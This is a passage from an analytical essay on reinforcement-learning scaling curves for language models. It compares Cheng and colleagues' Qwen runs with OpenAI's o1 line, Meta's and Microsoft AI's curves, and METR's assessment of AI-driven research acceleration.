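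So a change in training tasks can steepen an AIME curve, at least over a limited range. It is doubtful how far this generalises. Cheng and colleagues report only one run of each kind, and AIME has only 30 questions a year, so a few questions can noticeably change the slope. In the ScaleRL study, adding coding to maths training barely changed the maths curve. The benefit may depend on the particular problems or on the base model.

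### What happened when training continued

Cheng and colleagues then extended both runs to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute, to see whether the fitted curves could predict the later scores. The maths run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run levelled off, and the S-curve predicted its later scores better, both on average and on MATH500, AIME and ACPBench.

The levelling-off is the more secure of these two results. For the mixed run, the straight line predicted that doubling the compute would add nearly 7 points on AIME 2024, while the S-curve predicted about 2. For the maths run, the predictions were about 4 points and 2. The difference for the maths run is less than one question is worth, so staying near the line over such a short extension is weak evidence that a run will keep following it.

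The steeper run therefore flattened sooner. A developer extrapolating from its first 200 steps would have wrongly expected its lead to keep widening. Predictions were less reliable on coding and planning tests than on maths. Scores on individual tests were noisier than their average, which is another reason to be careful when fitting a trend to a few AIME results.

Cheng and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for why straight lines are so common. In their simplified model, a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and RL raises the chance that it chooses a valid one. They prove that a straight line and an S-curve both closely approximate the resulting scores over a limited part of training. The proof assumes a single training problem and treats training time as compute, so its setting differs greatly from a company's training run. But if real training works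 at all like this, a good recipe and a bad one would each produce a roughly straight line for a while.

### Setting the new curves beside o1's

OpenAI's line and the newer ones differ in almost everything that a fair comparison would hold fixed.

| Curve | What it measures | Horizontal axis | What changed along the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and o3 | AIME | RL compute, in relative units | Tools and training data, possibly thinking time |
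| Muse Spark | Training tasks and a held-out set | Steps | Probably the length of rollouts |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | AIME 2025, programming, software engineering | Steps | Base model, length limit, algorithm |
| Cheng and colleagues' Qwen runs | Five maths, coding and planning tests | GPU-hours | Length of rollouts |

Even the Qwen runs, which have the most useful axis, can't be compared directly with o1. The maths run's slope of 13 points on AIME 2024 is lower than o1's and the mixed run's slope of 22 is higher, but OpenAI started from a different model, used different problems and covered a far wider range of compute. Any of these differences could explain gaps of this size.

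The straight lines from Meta and Microsoft AI show that RL kept improving performance through long runs. This is evidence against the view that RL soon stops working, but Ord's argument doesn't depend on that view, and his line for o1 and o3 was also straight. His argument about cost depends on how steep a company's line is, and a recipe that gains 15 points per tenfold increase in compute looks as straight on a logarithmic axis as one that gains 30.

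Neither Meta nor Microsoft AI compares an old and a new RL recipe on the same compute axis, which would answer this question, but both publish this kind of comparison for pre-training. Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models it had trained and calculated how much compute its old and new methods need to reach the same performance. The new recipe needed less than a tenth as much as Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model. Microsoft AI calculates how much more compute its old setup would need to match a new one, and it repeats the test at several model sizes because the benefit of a change often shrinks as compute grows.

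Benefits may shrink in RL too, as SDPO's narrowing lead over GRPO suggested. A recipe that looks much better in a small test could add little to the slope of a large run's training curve.

### Can rapid progress stand in for a training curve?

No direct comparison is available, but the pace of progress at the leading companies is indirect evidence. Progress has sped up, at least at Anthropic, whereas one might expect it to have slowed by now if RL were giving such poor returns. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for the assessment, which was published in November 2026.

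RL may well have contributed, since well-specified tasks have clear standards of success and so suit RL. But progress can speed up without a steeper slope. Suppose each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 15 points. A company that triples its RL compute each year gains about 7 points a year. If it switches to a tenfold increase each year, it gains 15 points a year, about twice as fast, with the same recipe.

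Better pre-training could have the same effect. Meta's tenfold saving would let a company train a much stronger base model on the same budget, and RL would then start from a higher score and perhaps raise it faster. Extra inference compute can also raise scores without further training. Meta reports that Muse Spark's mode for running several agents in parallel significantly improves results on difficult tasks, and that it scores 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions.

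METR thinks most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. That help could lead to better RL recipes, but also to better pre-training data, faster software or quicker experiments. Within RL, researchers who find twice as many constant-factor compute savings a year will improve their models faster even if every recipe has o1's slope. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed.

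Even the size of AI's contribution to research is hard to measure. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. It concluded that the survey gave little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, the wording and framing of its questions, and people's difficulty giving well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The November assessment had better access, but it still measured the combined result of everything the company does.

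Fast progress in 2026 is also consistent with Ord's forecast, since by February he expected appreciable slowing only from 2027. But such progress makes it less likely that weak returns from RL alone would soon slow the whole field.
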